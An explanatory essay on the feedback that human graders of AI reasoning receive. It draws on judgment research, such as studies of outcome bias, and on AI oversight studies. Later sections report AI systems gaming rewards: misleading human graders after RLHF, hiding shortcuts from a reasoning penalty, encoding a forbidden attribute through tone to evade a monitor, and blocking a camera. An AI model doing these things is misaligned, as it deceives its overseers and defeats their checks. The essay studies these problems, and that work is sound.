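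Other experiments make the finding look less secure. A Chinese study of feedback delay and mask type, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, compared delays of half a second and three seconds. The longer delay harmed learning by feel when another striped patch filled the gap, but not when the gap was black. Dunn, Newell and Kalish ran four experiments on the same question in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (2012), and they doubt that two separate learning systems are needed to explain the results. Ell, Ing and Maddox found in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (2009) that delay can also harm rule learning if the task puts a heavy load on working memory.

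Skilled intuition can develop in real jobs even when feedback takes longer than a few seconds. The neonatal nurses had to wait for blood tests, and weather forecasters wait up to a day. They probably manage because they still remember the case when the result comes in. Few graders could remember step 5 of a memo they read ten years earlier.

Longer delays also make it harder for the judge to work out which decision led to which result, because many things happen in the meantime. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) used computer simulations to test four learning rules, some simple and some sophisticated. Each rule divided resources between activities whose results took different lengths of time to appear. All four found the best division when the delays were short or when the rule assumed the correct length. When a rule assumed the wrong length,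 it learned much more slowly and often settled on a poor division.

The same researchers' earlier paper, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, gives the example of factory managers who can spend time on production now or on improving the process. Suppose a manager expects improvement work to show results within a month when it takes a year. Output falls for the first few months with no visible benefit, so the manager moves people back to production. Output rises at once, which appears to confirm the decision. The simulations involved no human managers, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in factories. But they show that a wrong idea of the delay can be enough to prevent learning, even for a learner that never forgets or gets tired.

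### Unclear results and too few of them

A result can arrive on time and still be hard to interpret. In an example from Larrick and Feiler, emergency physicians see how a patient does in the first hours but not the full long-term effects of their decisions. Even if they learned how the patient eventually did, later treatment and the patient's own behaviour would have affected that outcome too. Similarly, if fewer teachers left and local rents fell after the bonus began, the grader couldn't easily tell how much the bonus had reduced departures.

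Now suppose that every result is prompt and perfectly clear. A grader wants to know whether plans that start by comparing several options do better than plans that start with a favourite. In truth, 60% of the first kind succeed and 50% of the second. The grader would like an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard two-sided test, which has a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of resolved cases needed of each kind is

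$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. That makes 770 cases in all. A grader who learns the results of 20 plans a year would need more than 38 years.

After one year, with ten plans of each kind, the worse kind would have more successes about one time in four, and the two would be tied about one time in six. A careful grader could easily spend the first few years believing the opposite of the truth. Bigger differences are much easier to learn. If the success rates were 80% and 50%, about 36 plans of each kind would be enough, or less than four years' work.

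A real memo has many cues at once, so the grader also has to work out which of them mattered. In the earlier example of a long-run policy, predictability was 0.3, so the best weighting of the cues explains 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in outcomes. The rest comes from things those cues do not capture. A grader who revises their weights after every surprise is mostly reacting to noise and becomes less consistent as a result.

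Psychologists have tried explaining the task to people instead. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989, and Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues describe the review's findings in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. The review divided such explanations into three parts. Task information is how the cues relate to the outcome, for example that a comparison group matters more than the number of schools in a study. Cognitive information is how the judge has been weighting the cues, and functional validity information is how well the judge's verdicts have matched the outcomes. Outcome feedback alone had improved accuracy little in these noisy tasks, and the review suggested that most of the benefit of explanation came from task information.

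This makes sense, because task information condenses the results of many cases into something the judge can use at once. But someone must first collect those cases. A laboratory experimenter knows the true weights because they built the task, but nobody knows the weights for ten-year education policies. Task information, the better form of teaching, is therefore unavailable for step 5, for much the same reasons that outcomes are.

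### Plans that nobody carries out

Managers usually find out how the people they hired perform, but rarely how the people they turned down would have performed. Larrick and Feiler take this point from a 1978 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth. Because of this missing feedback, a judge with no skill can have an encouraging record.

Suppose 100 plans reach a grader who can approve 30 of them, and that 60 of the 100 would succeed if someone carried them out. The grader chooses at random. On average, the results are these:

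| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (30) | 18 | 12 |
| Rejected (70) | 42 | 28 |

The ministry carries out only the approved plans, so the grader sees 18 successes and 12 failures and feels reasonably skilled. The rejected plans would have succeeded at the same rate, 42 out of 70, but nobody finds this out. The grader judged 46 of the 100 plans correctly, approving 18 good ones and rejecting 28 bad ones. Even a grader who chose worse than chance, with 16 successes out of 30, would see more successes than failures.

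Approval can also help a plan succeed. If approved plans get money and capable staff that raise their success rate from 60% to 80%, the random grader sees 24 successes out of 30. The grader has affected the outcome, as the typhoid physician did with his unwashed hands, and then takes that outcome as evidence of good judgment.

A mistake lasts longer when it keeps a judge from seeing the evidence against it. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never learn that it was better than it seemed. Suppose graders give up on a type of step if its first two cases fail. If that type succeeds 60% of the time, 16% of graders (0.4 × 0.4) would abandon it and see no further cases that could change their minds. But a grader who has early luck with a poor type of step keeps approving it, so later failures can correct the mistake.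 Over time, graders are likely to become too suspicious of unfamiliar approaches that went badly at first.

Even the results of approved plans can give incomplete feedback. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. Sales match demand when stock is left over, but when it runs out, the managers don't know how much more they could have sold. They underestimate demand as a result, even with training and an incentive to be accurate. Similarly, a ministry whose plan meets its target may never learn that a rejected plan would have done twice as well.

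### Judging the reasoning by the result

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the thinking behind it. This is a problem for graders who wait for the outcome before judging the reasoning.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a painful heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this same decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

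The experimenters had asked the students to rate the quality of the thinking. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had been influenced by them.

Baron and Hershey ruled out fairly well, with a later experiment about gambling, that the students took the death as a sign that the physician had missed something. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the result, so he could not have known anything about it that the participants didn't. Participants rated his choice from 30 to −30. They rated the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

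Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory, as many of the original students had done. The outcome's effect on ratings was larger than in the original study, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

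Experts reviewing work in their own field are also influenced by its outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

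Knowing the outcome can even change what experts see. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret that patient's chest x-ray differently from those who don't. The site advises hospitals to keep the outcome from anyone classifying a diagnostic mistake.

Outcomes can be useful in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that the decision maker knew something the judge did not, which matters most when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. An AI system might leave an inconvenient fact out of its memo, and the policy's failure would give the grader a reason to look for it. Outcomes also help people estimate probabilities for similar future decisions.

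But a single outcome should usually change a judge's opinion very little. Suppose half of all plans are sound and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half are unsound and succeed 50% of the time. A success raises the probability that a plan was sound from 50% to about 55%, and a failure lowers it to about 44%. The anaesthesiologists' ratings changed much more than this, even though the description of the care was the same regardless of the injury's severity.

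### Keeping score

A single outcome is misleading, so graders should judge the reasoning without knowing the result. They should learn from results only after many have come in, when the results are informative.

A grader has to record the verdict before anyone knows the outcome, preferably with a probability, because people can't reliably reconstruct it later. Baron and Hershey cite experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had learned how an event ended overestimated the probability they would have given that outcome without knowing it. This is hindsight bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, conclude that it operates independently of outcome bias, so a grader who tries to correct for one may still have the other.

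Checking calibration also requires scoring many cases together. A count over 200 forecasts, for example, is nearly enough to settle whether a weather forecaster is well calibrated. Graders could keep a similar count for each type of step and compare the success rate of the steps they approved with the rate for all steps of that type. That comparison requires results from some rejected plans too, so the ministry would have to carry out a few, ideally chosen at random.

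Graders can pool their cases. Larrick and Feiler stress that people can learn collectively what none of them could learn alone, as medical students do when they study treatments before they see patients. A hundred graders who each got 20 results a year would have 2,000 in total. They could collect the 770 cases in the earlier example in about five months if they used the same categories and the results came in promptly.

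This method is less suited to training intuition than to teaching rules. In Smith, Boomer and colleagues' *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, some people got feedback only after a block of trials, with their correct answers and errors grouped separately. They could still learn categories that followed a simple rule, but learning by feel disappeared completely. Graders with a written record could match each result to its case, which the people in this experiment could not do. Even so, scoring in batches will probably teach graders rules, such as "plans without a comparison group fail more often", and do little to develop the intuition a nurse has about a single case. This may matter little for long-run policy, where the cues are too weak for such intuition to be very useful.

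Even an ideal record would have no scores for ten-year plans until ten years had passed. Those scores would apply to the kind of memo AI systems wrote a decade earlier.

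## How training changes what graders see

Experience with past memos helps a grader only if the next memo resembles them. Cues must keep the same relation to outcomes over time, a condition called stationarity, and in many jobs this fails to some degree. The personnel manager's test scores changed meaning when the local university lowered its standards. But the manager's reading of the scores did not cause the university to lower its standards, and buildings do not burn differently because fire commanders have learned the warning signs.

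Training an AI on graders' verdicts makes whatever the graders reward more common in its reasoning, including anything they mistake for sound reasoning. Over time, the cues they relied on to recognize good reasoning therefore appear more often in bad reasoning.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example from 2017. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they approved because it looked like a grasp on video. A hand that seems closed around a ball is normally good evidence of a grasp, but it became worse evidence when training rewarded anything that looked the same on video.

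Lang and Forré propose working out what the grader believed had happened and treating the approval as approval of that. The robot would then learn that people like grasping, even though the video showed something else. Their work is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can model a grader's beliefs exactly. To apply their proposal to the memo on teachers, a developer would have to know, for example, that the grader passed step 1 believing that the ministry had compared departures with recruitment.

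### When a good sign stops being one

In the forecasting studies, people who compared an event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate. Suppose that a grader has learned to look for such comparisons in policy memos, and that half of the steps are good both before and after a round of training. The percentages in the first two rows are invented, and the last two rows follow from them.

| | Before training | After training |
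|---|---|---|
| Good steps that cite past cases | 60% | 95% |
| Bad steps that cite past cases | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that a step citing past cases is good | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that a step citing none is good | 33% | 33% |

After training, only 7.5% of steps lack a comparison, down from 60%. A missing comparison is still as bad a sign as it was before, but it is now so uncommon that the grader learns almost nothing from this cue, despite being just as skilled.

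The grader can't tell from the memos that 75% has become 51%. The grader learned from the old model's memos and is now judging the new model's, which is the mismatch between settings that makes an environment wicked. Outcome feedback could eventually correct the mistake, but only if it came from the new model's work. In the earlier example, a grader needed 770 resolved cases to learn how informative one cue was, and each new model could require another 770.

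Some cues remain much more reliable than others after training. If a grader redoes the multiplication in step 3 and gets $48 million, the step is right, whatever the model's training rewarded. A model can pass that check only by multiplying correctly, so training against it improves the arithmetic. But a model can cite past cases without choosing relevant ones or drawing the right lesson from them. The loss of stationarity therefore mostly affects the steps that graders judge by intuition, where they already had the least feedback.

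### How much of a higher rating is quality

A simple model shows how much a developer gains by choosing steps that graders like. Suppose a step's rating is

$$R = Q + P$$

where $Q$ is the step's true quality and $P$ is its polish, meaning everything else that raises the grader's opinion, such as fluency, a confident tone or length. Quality and polish are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$. If a developer selects steps whose ratings are higher than average by an amount $g$, their quality is higher on average by

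$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_P^2}\; g$$

An unusually high rating usually comes from both quality and polish, and whichever varies more contributes more. If their variances are equal, half of any gain in rating comes from quality, but if the variance of polish is four times as large, only a fifth does.

Now apply this to choosing the best of 96 candidate steps, as in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, with a reward model that reproduces the grader's ratings perfectly. The best of 96 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. In units of one standard deviation of quality, selection gives these gains:

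| | Gain in rating | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings reflect quality alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Polish varies as much as quality | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Polish has four times the variance | 5.6 | 1.1 |

In the last row, ratings rise the most but quality rises the least, so a developer who watched only the ratings would think that training was the most successful.

Even if people who think clearly also tend to write clearly, the resulting correlation between polish and quality helps only a little. With a correlation of 0.5, quality's share stays at one half when the variances are equal and rises from one fifth to two sevenths when polish has four times the variance of quality.

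Selection also changes how polish relates to quality among the selected steps. If two steps have the same rating, the one with an extra point of polish must have one less point of quality. A grader who sees only highly rated steps could therefore be right to treat unusual polish as a warning, even though polish was unrelated to quality in the original mixture.

Quality's share can also shrink over several rounds. A model may soon write steps about as good as it can manage, which leaves little variation in quality to select from. If the variance of quality falls to a quarter of its starting value while the variance of polish stays the same, quality's share falls from one half to one fifth.

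Real training can produce kinds of polish that no untrained model writes, and quality and polish may not follow bell curves. The fractions illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real system.

### Graders before and after training

Researchers can measure the effect by asking people to judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for question answering and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The table gives the share of judgments that were wrong.

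| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance at judging whether its answers were correct, and were wrong more than half the time.

The models are from 2024, so the figures don't measure current systems. Lang and Forré point out that the people in this study had limited time or competence for the tasks, and an expert with a free week might have done much better. But a developer who needs thousands of step labels can't spend a week on each one. The researchers could count the errors because both tasks had answers they could check. Nobody could do the same for step 5 of the memo until the results of the policies were known, so a similar decline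 there could go unnoticed for years.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as the developer intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

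The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, the model used words related to such shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably have thought that the penalty was working.

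If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and was not part of training any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

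This creates a problem for process supervision, because the reasoning that graders label can serve two purposes. In the memo on teachers, the reasoning is part of the product, which the ministry wants to be as good as possible. Reasoning can also be evidence of how the model reached its answer, and training on a negative label may remove that evidence without removing the behaviour. A developer can still use graders to improve the memo. But if graders also mark down the private notes in which the model admits that it invented the 30% in step 2, the next model may still invent the figure and leave out the admission.

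### Training one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking that takes a single step from reward hacking that needs several steps working together. MONA, a DeepMind training method, targets the multi-step kind. When the system takes an action, an overseer estimates how useful it will be later, and MONA rewards the action only on that estimate. Training therefore does not reward an early action for making a later trick possible.

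In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so its code scored well but did badly on better, held-out tests. The training method MONA used the same rewards but did not reinforce the test-writing step for the score the code later earned. With MONA, the model got a lower measured score but wrote better code.

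Another experiment shows that a person reading a model's output might see little of the information behind its decision. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model soon avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

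The model did this through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh applicant with almost no income left after expenses got a favourable account of her finances. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described the same finances as a cause for concern. Either summary would look reasonable to a grader who saw only that one. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

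All of this depends on the overseer's foresight, because training doesn't use an action's later results. If the overseer can't tell a useful action from one that only sounds useful, training has no other way to separate them.

Farquhar and colleagues rank, by safety, several ways for overseers to decide whether to approve an action. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, which restricts the system to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the system continues the task, without watching what it does next, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one.

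An overseer with poor foresight could rely on better forecasters, for instance by opening a prediction market, but this has its own danger. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score for the summary. The overseer would then approve it without knowing why it would score well.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of running the plan to see what happens. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and they used the result as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still optimising only one step at a time. The experiments on outcome bias gave a psychological reason to keep the result from anyone judging a decision. This experiment gives another reason, which would apply even to an overseer without that bias.

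### An overseer that learned from examples

In most of these experiments, the researchers designed MONA's approval signal for the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve, as a reward model does. In a small grid, the system is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The system can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both into the hole for a higher score.

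Heath trained two simple statistical models on examples, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belonged to cheating. Heath used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| | Intended behaviour | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

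With the learned overseer, the system never cheated but usually failed to do the task. As Heath points out, a system that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

The gap between 99.9% and 11.9% may also partly reflect differences in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imperfect foresight. The first two rows come from data released by the original researchers, with around a million training steps. Heath's best run with a learned overseer had 1,536, and most of the new results come from single runs. Longer training might bring back the intended behaviour, or the cheating. In the same environment, Farquhar and colleagues had found that a system could still do well with quite noisy approval if they let it optimise over more than one step. The reproduction therefore doesn't settle how much an imperfect overseer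 worsens results. It does show that results with an ideal overseer can't be assumed to hold for one that has to learn from examples, as a grader of policy memos does.

### Is a single step harder to fake?

On a sceptical view, this kind of training teaches a system to make each step look good to an auditor, whether or not the step advances the project. The system would first learn to explain clearly why it proposes a step, which is welcome. Its explanations could then become more elaborate and gradually turn manipulative, or even false where the auditor can't check them.

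Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA leaves a system with an incentive to make a person believe that an action will turn out well, and that it does nothing to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear. They add that letting the system explain its action before the overseer decides can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Graders of written reasoning are nearly always in that situation, because they are grading the explanation itself.

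The sceptics also doubt that a good auditor could reward the right steps. Suppose the system pauses its work on the memo and proposes asking the ministry how many departing teachers moved to another school in the same district. The answer could show that transfers explain part of the shortage, or the question could waste a week. Whether it is worth asking may depend on a pattern the system found in hundreds of pages of records. A grader can easily see that the question is sensible, but might have to read the same records to see that it is better than dozens of other sensible questions. The audit would then take nearly as much work as the project.

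Defenders of grading single steps reply that judging the result of a long task is even harder. A long task gives a system more ways to mislead graders, including using early steps to interfere with how people judge later ones. It can also lead to situations that no human has seen before. Wrongly approving a single step usually does limited damage. If a grader approves a request for the wrong table of figures, the system can request the right one in the next step. Defenders therefore think a system that games single steps is more likely to be useless than dangerous.

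The reply is a fairly convincing argument about safety, and some sceptics accept that steps which look better than they are would be a much smaller problem than a system that schemes over months. It is a weaker argument about whether graders can pick good steps. In the rating model, it amounts to claiming that polish varies less, relative to quality, in single steps than in long results. That is very plausible for step 3 of the memo, where polish can hardly affect a grader who redoes the multiplication.

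Shortening the steps doesn't help much with step 5. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which works when a step is hard to judge because it contains too much. Step 5 is a single sentence, and it is hard to judge because its effects extend over ten years. Even if a developer divided the memo into fifty steps instead of five, one of them would still recommend a decade of spending.

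## The feedback that graders of AI reasoning receive

Graders of AI reasoning rarely learn how a recommended policy turned out, but they do get other feedback. Researchers mix gold questions, whose answers they fixed in advance, into the graders' work. Reviewers correct labels, and graders meet to discuss cases they disagreed on. All of this is agreement feedback, which shows graders whether their verdict matched someone else's. In mathematics it usually also shows whether the verdict was right, because anyone with the skill can redo the step and see who made the mistake.

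### Mathematics with the answer in hand

In the word-problem study by Uesato and colleagues, graders could see the reference solution. They marked the first step that contained a major mistake, meaning the step stated something incorrect or someone would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

To join the pool, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. Three of the researchers had agreed on where each of these mistakes was. Of the 91 candidates, 21 joined. Such a short test lets some weak graders through, since someone who finds the right step 60% of the time would pass almost half the time. The researchers therefore gave a fifth of the training problems to more than one grader and discarded the labels of four graders who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. When they read the disputed cases, they found that these four had typically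 made errors.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used far more labels and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Graders marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

These graders saw the final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they at first asked graders to correct the faulty steps as well. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid route.

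Before the main phase, each grader had to label 30 gold problems and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed in another 10 to 20 gold problems. They used the results to remove graders whose work had declined too much and to write teaching material on common mistakes.

To test the reward model trained on these labels, Lightman and colleagues had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained with outcome supervision and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

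The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of process supervision. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used their large reward model in place of human graders and trained small models on identical solutions, and process supervision again did better. It also did better on more than 200 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, scoring 72.9% compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision.

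Proofs are harder to grade because they have no final answer to compare. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof. The company Turing supplied 52 graders, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The graders had the official solutions, could use the internet and mathematical software, and learned the instructions over several pilot rounds in which they reviewed samples with the researchers. After the first grading, each solution went through three rounds of review.

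The instructions left graders little room for personal judgment. If a solution used a known theorem, the grader had to verify that all the theorem's assumptions held. If it justified a second case with "by a similar argument", the grader had to check that a similar argument worked. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound.

This took more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes a step. At that pace, producing 800,000 labels would take more than 100 people a full year. Proof-checking software now verifies many steps in mathematics without a human grader, but a person or an AI system must first write the proof in a language the software can read.

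### How much the answer helps

Graders who know the correct answer to a mathematics problem can tell when a solution must contain at least one wrong step, so they know to look for it. This differs from judging a medical decision, where knowing the result biases people. In the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that their reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly.

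Graders agree much less when the answer gives no such warning. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the study by Uesato and colleagues, graders agreed 92% of the time about the first wrong step in solutions to the training problems, which were hard for the model. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.915. Chance agreement is low in this task because a solution has several steps to choose from. For other solutions, which had the correct final answer, graders had to say whether all the reasoning was sound. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. This implies that chance alone would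 have produced about 80% agreement, as it would if each grader passed 89% of solutions at random.

The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. In one of their examples, a grader failed a solution because of a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have passed it. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the researchers had already dropped the graders who disagreed most on the training problems. Still, these graders were judging school arithmetic with a worked solution beside them. A grader of the memo on teachers can't use a wrong final answer as a sign that step 1 or step 5 is a mistake.

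The gold questions for PRM800K tested only whether graders could find mistakes. Researchers marked the steps that a grader could reasonably call incorrect, then checked whether graders called them incorrect. The questions did not test whether graders could tell a positive step from a neutral one, which depends on whether the step makes progress and is the judgment most like the ones in the memo.

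That distinction mattered early in the project. Graders at first labelled several alternatives for each next step, and the solution continued from a positive one or, if there was none, from a neutral one. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". People notice this in a mathematics problem when the solution doesn't reach an answer, but a research plan made of reasonable steps could go on for years before anyone noticed the lack of progress.

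The success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about fields without answers. The 78.2% and the 72.4% are the shares of chosen solutions that ended correctly, so the researchers needed an answer key to calculate them. Nobody could run the same comparison on ten-year policy memos. Uesato and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about generalising from mathematics, where faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on results also improves the reasoning. In other fields, bad behaviour can produce good ratings, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. OpenAI wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

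### Paid experts in open-ended fields

Companies and researchers now pay people to grade AI work on law, business, teaching, investment and the news. Often one organisation writes the guidelines and another finds the graders. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how well automated measures match human preferences, 46 contractors compared documents for $35 an hour. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents. A separate team recruited them, checked their work and handled all contact, so the researchers never spoke to the contractors.

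Forum AI, a company that builds automated systems to evaluate AI answers, recruits more senior people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of large financial institutions. The company used several hundred hours of interviews to write standards for judging AI answers. Other experts, such as tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat, then applied the standards.

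Graders usually practise before the main work begins. The procedure for *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, is fairly typical:

- Graders read a guide to 11 types of risk, with three worked examples of each. Every example comes with the correct label and an explanation.
- They label 15 or 30 cases alone.
- They discuss their disagreements as a group or, if they work online through a recruitment platform, in a shared document with replies from a moderator.
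- They start the main work once they have matched at least 80% of the gold labels in the practice round.

Some projects have no gold labels at this stage and rely on discussion. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests AI advice, two graders scored the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3, then compared scores and discussed any gap of two points or more. The team was also instructed to look for systematic biases, such as a grader who consistently scores one quality too low. Without an answer key, the main sign that a score is too low is that the other grader gave a higher one.

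Graders can also meet to agree on what a guideline means without rewriting it. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes how three contractors prepared to score 209 recordings for Salesforce. They first scored five recorded conversations, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator. They agreed on how to interpret the scales without changing the wording, and kept only informal notes.

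When experts at Forum AI still disagree, a senior expert chooses the label. If a standard keeps causing disputes, the company rewrites it. If the experts seem to have good reasons to differ, a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. This is a sensible way to finish a dataset, but the chosen label is then used to train or test an automated grader as if it were a verified answer.

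Projects can also remove people who disagree too often. The recruitment team for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* could exclude a contractor for failing attention checks or for low agreement with the others. It excluded one contractor, and restoring that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result by only 0.1 percentage points. But contractors who depend on such work still learn that they can lose it by disagreeing with their colleagues.

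Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions to support their approach, and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet them. This is plausible for some tasks in each field, such as a diagnosis that a blood test soon confirms. However, Shanteau's list of professions that perform poorly despite experience includes intelligence analysts and court judges, so a career in the field is not enough to make someone's intuition reliable.

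Graders bring earlier learning to the work, and some of it came from real outcomes. A physician who has followed thousands of patients keeps that knowledge even when the only feedback on grading AI answers is agreement with a colleague, but the grading adds nothing to it. If the physician has never seen the outcomes of some kind of judgment, 200 gold questions written by other physicians who haven't seen them either will not make up for that.

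### Learning the answer key

Suppose a company hires an education economist to grade policy memos, and one gold question is the memo on teachers. A senior economist has marked step 1 positive because most research on shortages starts with retention. The new grader marks it negative because they think this ministry's problem is recruitment. The system reports an error, and the teaching material explains why retention should come first. The grader will probably mark the next such step positive.

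The grader has learned something about the senior economist, but to learn about teacher shortages, the grader would need reason to believe that the senior economist's choices lead to better policies. If the senior economist never saw how such policies turned out either, no one giving or receiving the feedback knows how well they work.

A small model shows how much depends on the answer key. Suppose every question has two possible verdicts, the key is right on a share $k$ of them, and the grader matches the key on a share $m$. If the grader is as likely to match the key when it is wrong as when it is right, the grader's accuracy is

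$$a = mk + (1-m)(1-k)$$

The two terms cover the cases where the grader follows a correct key and where the grader departs from a wrong one. In the table, practice with gold questions raises the match from 75% to 95%.

| | Key right 98% of the time | Key right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 75% match | 74% | 55% |
| Accuracy at a 95% match | 93% | 59% |

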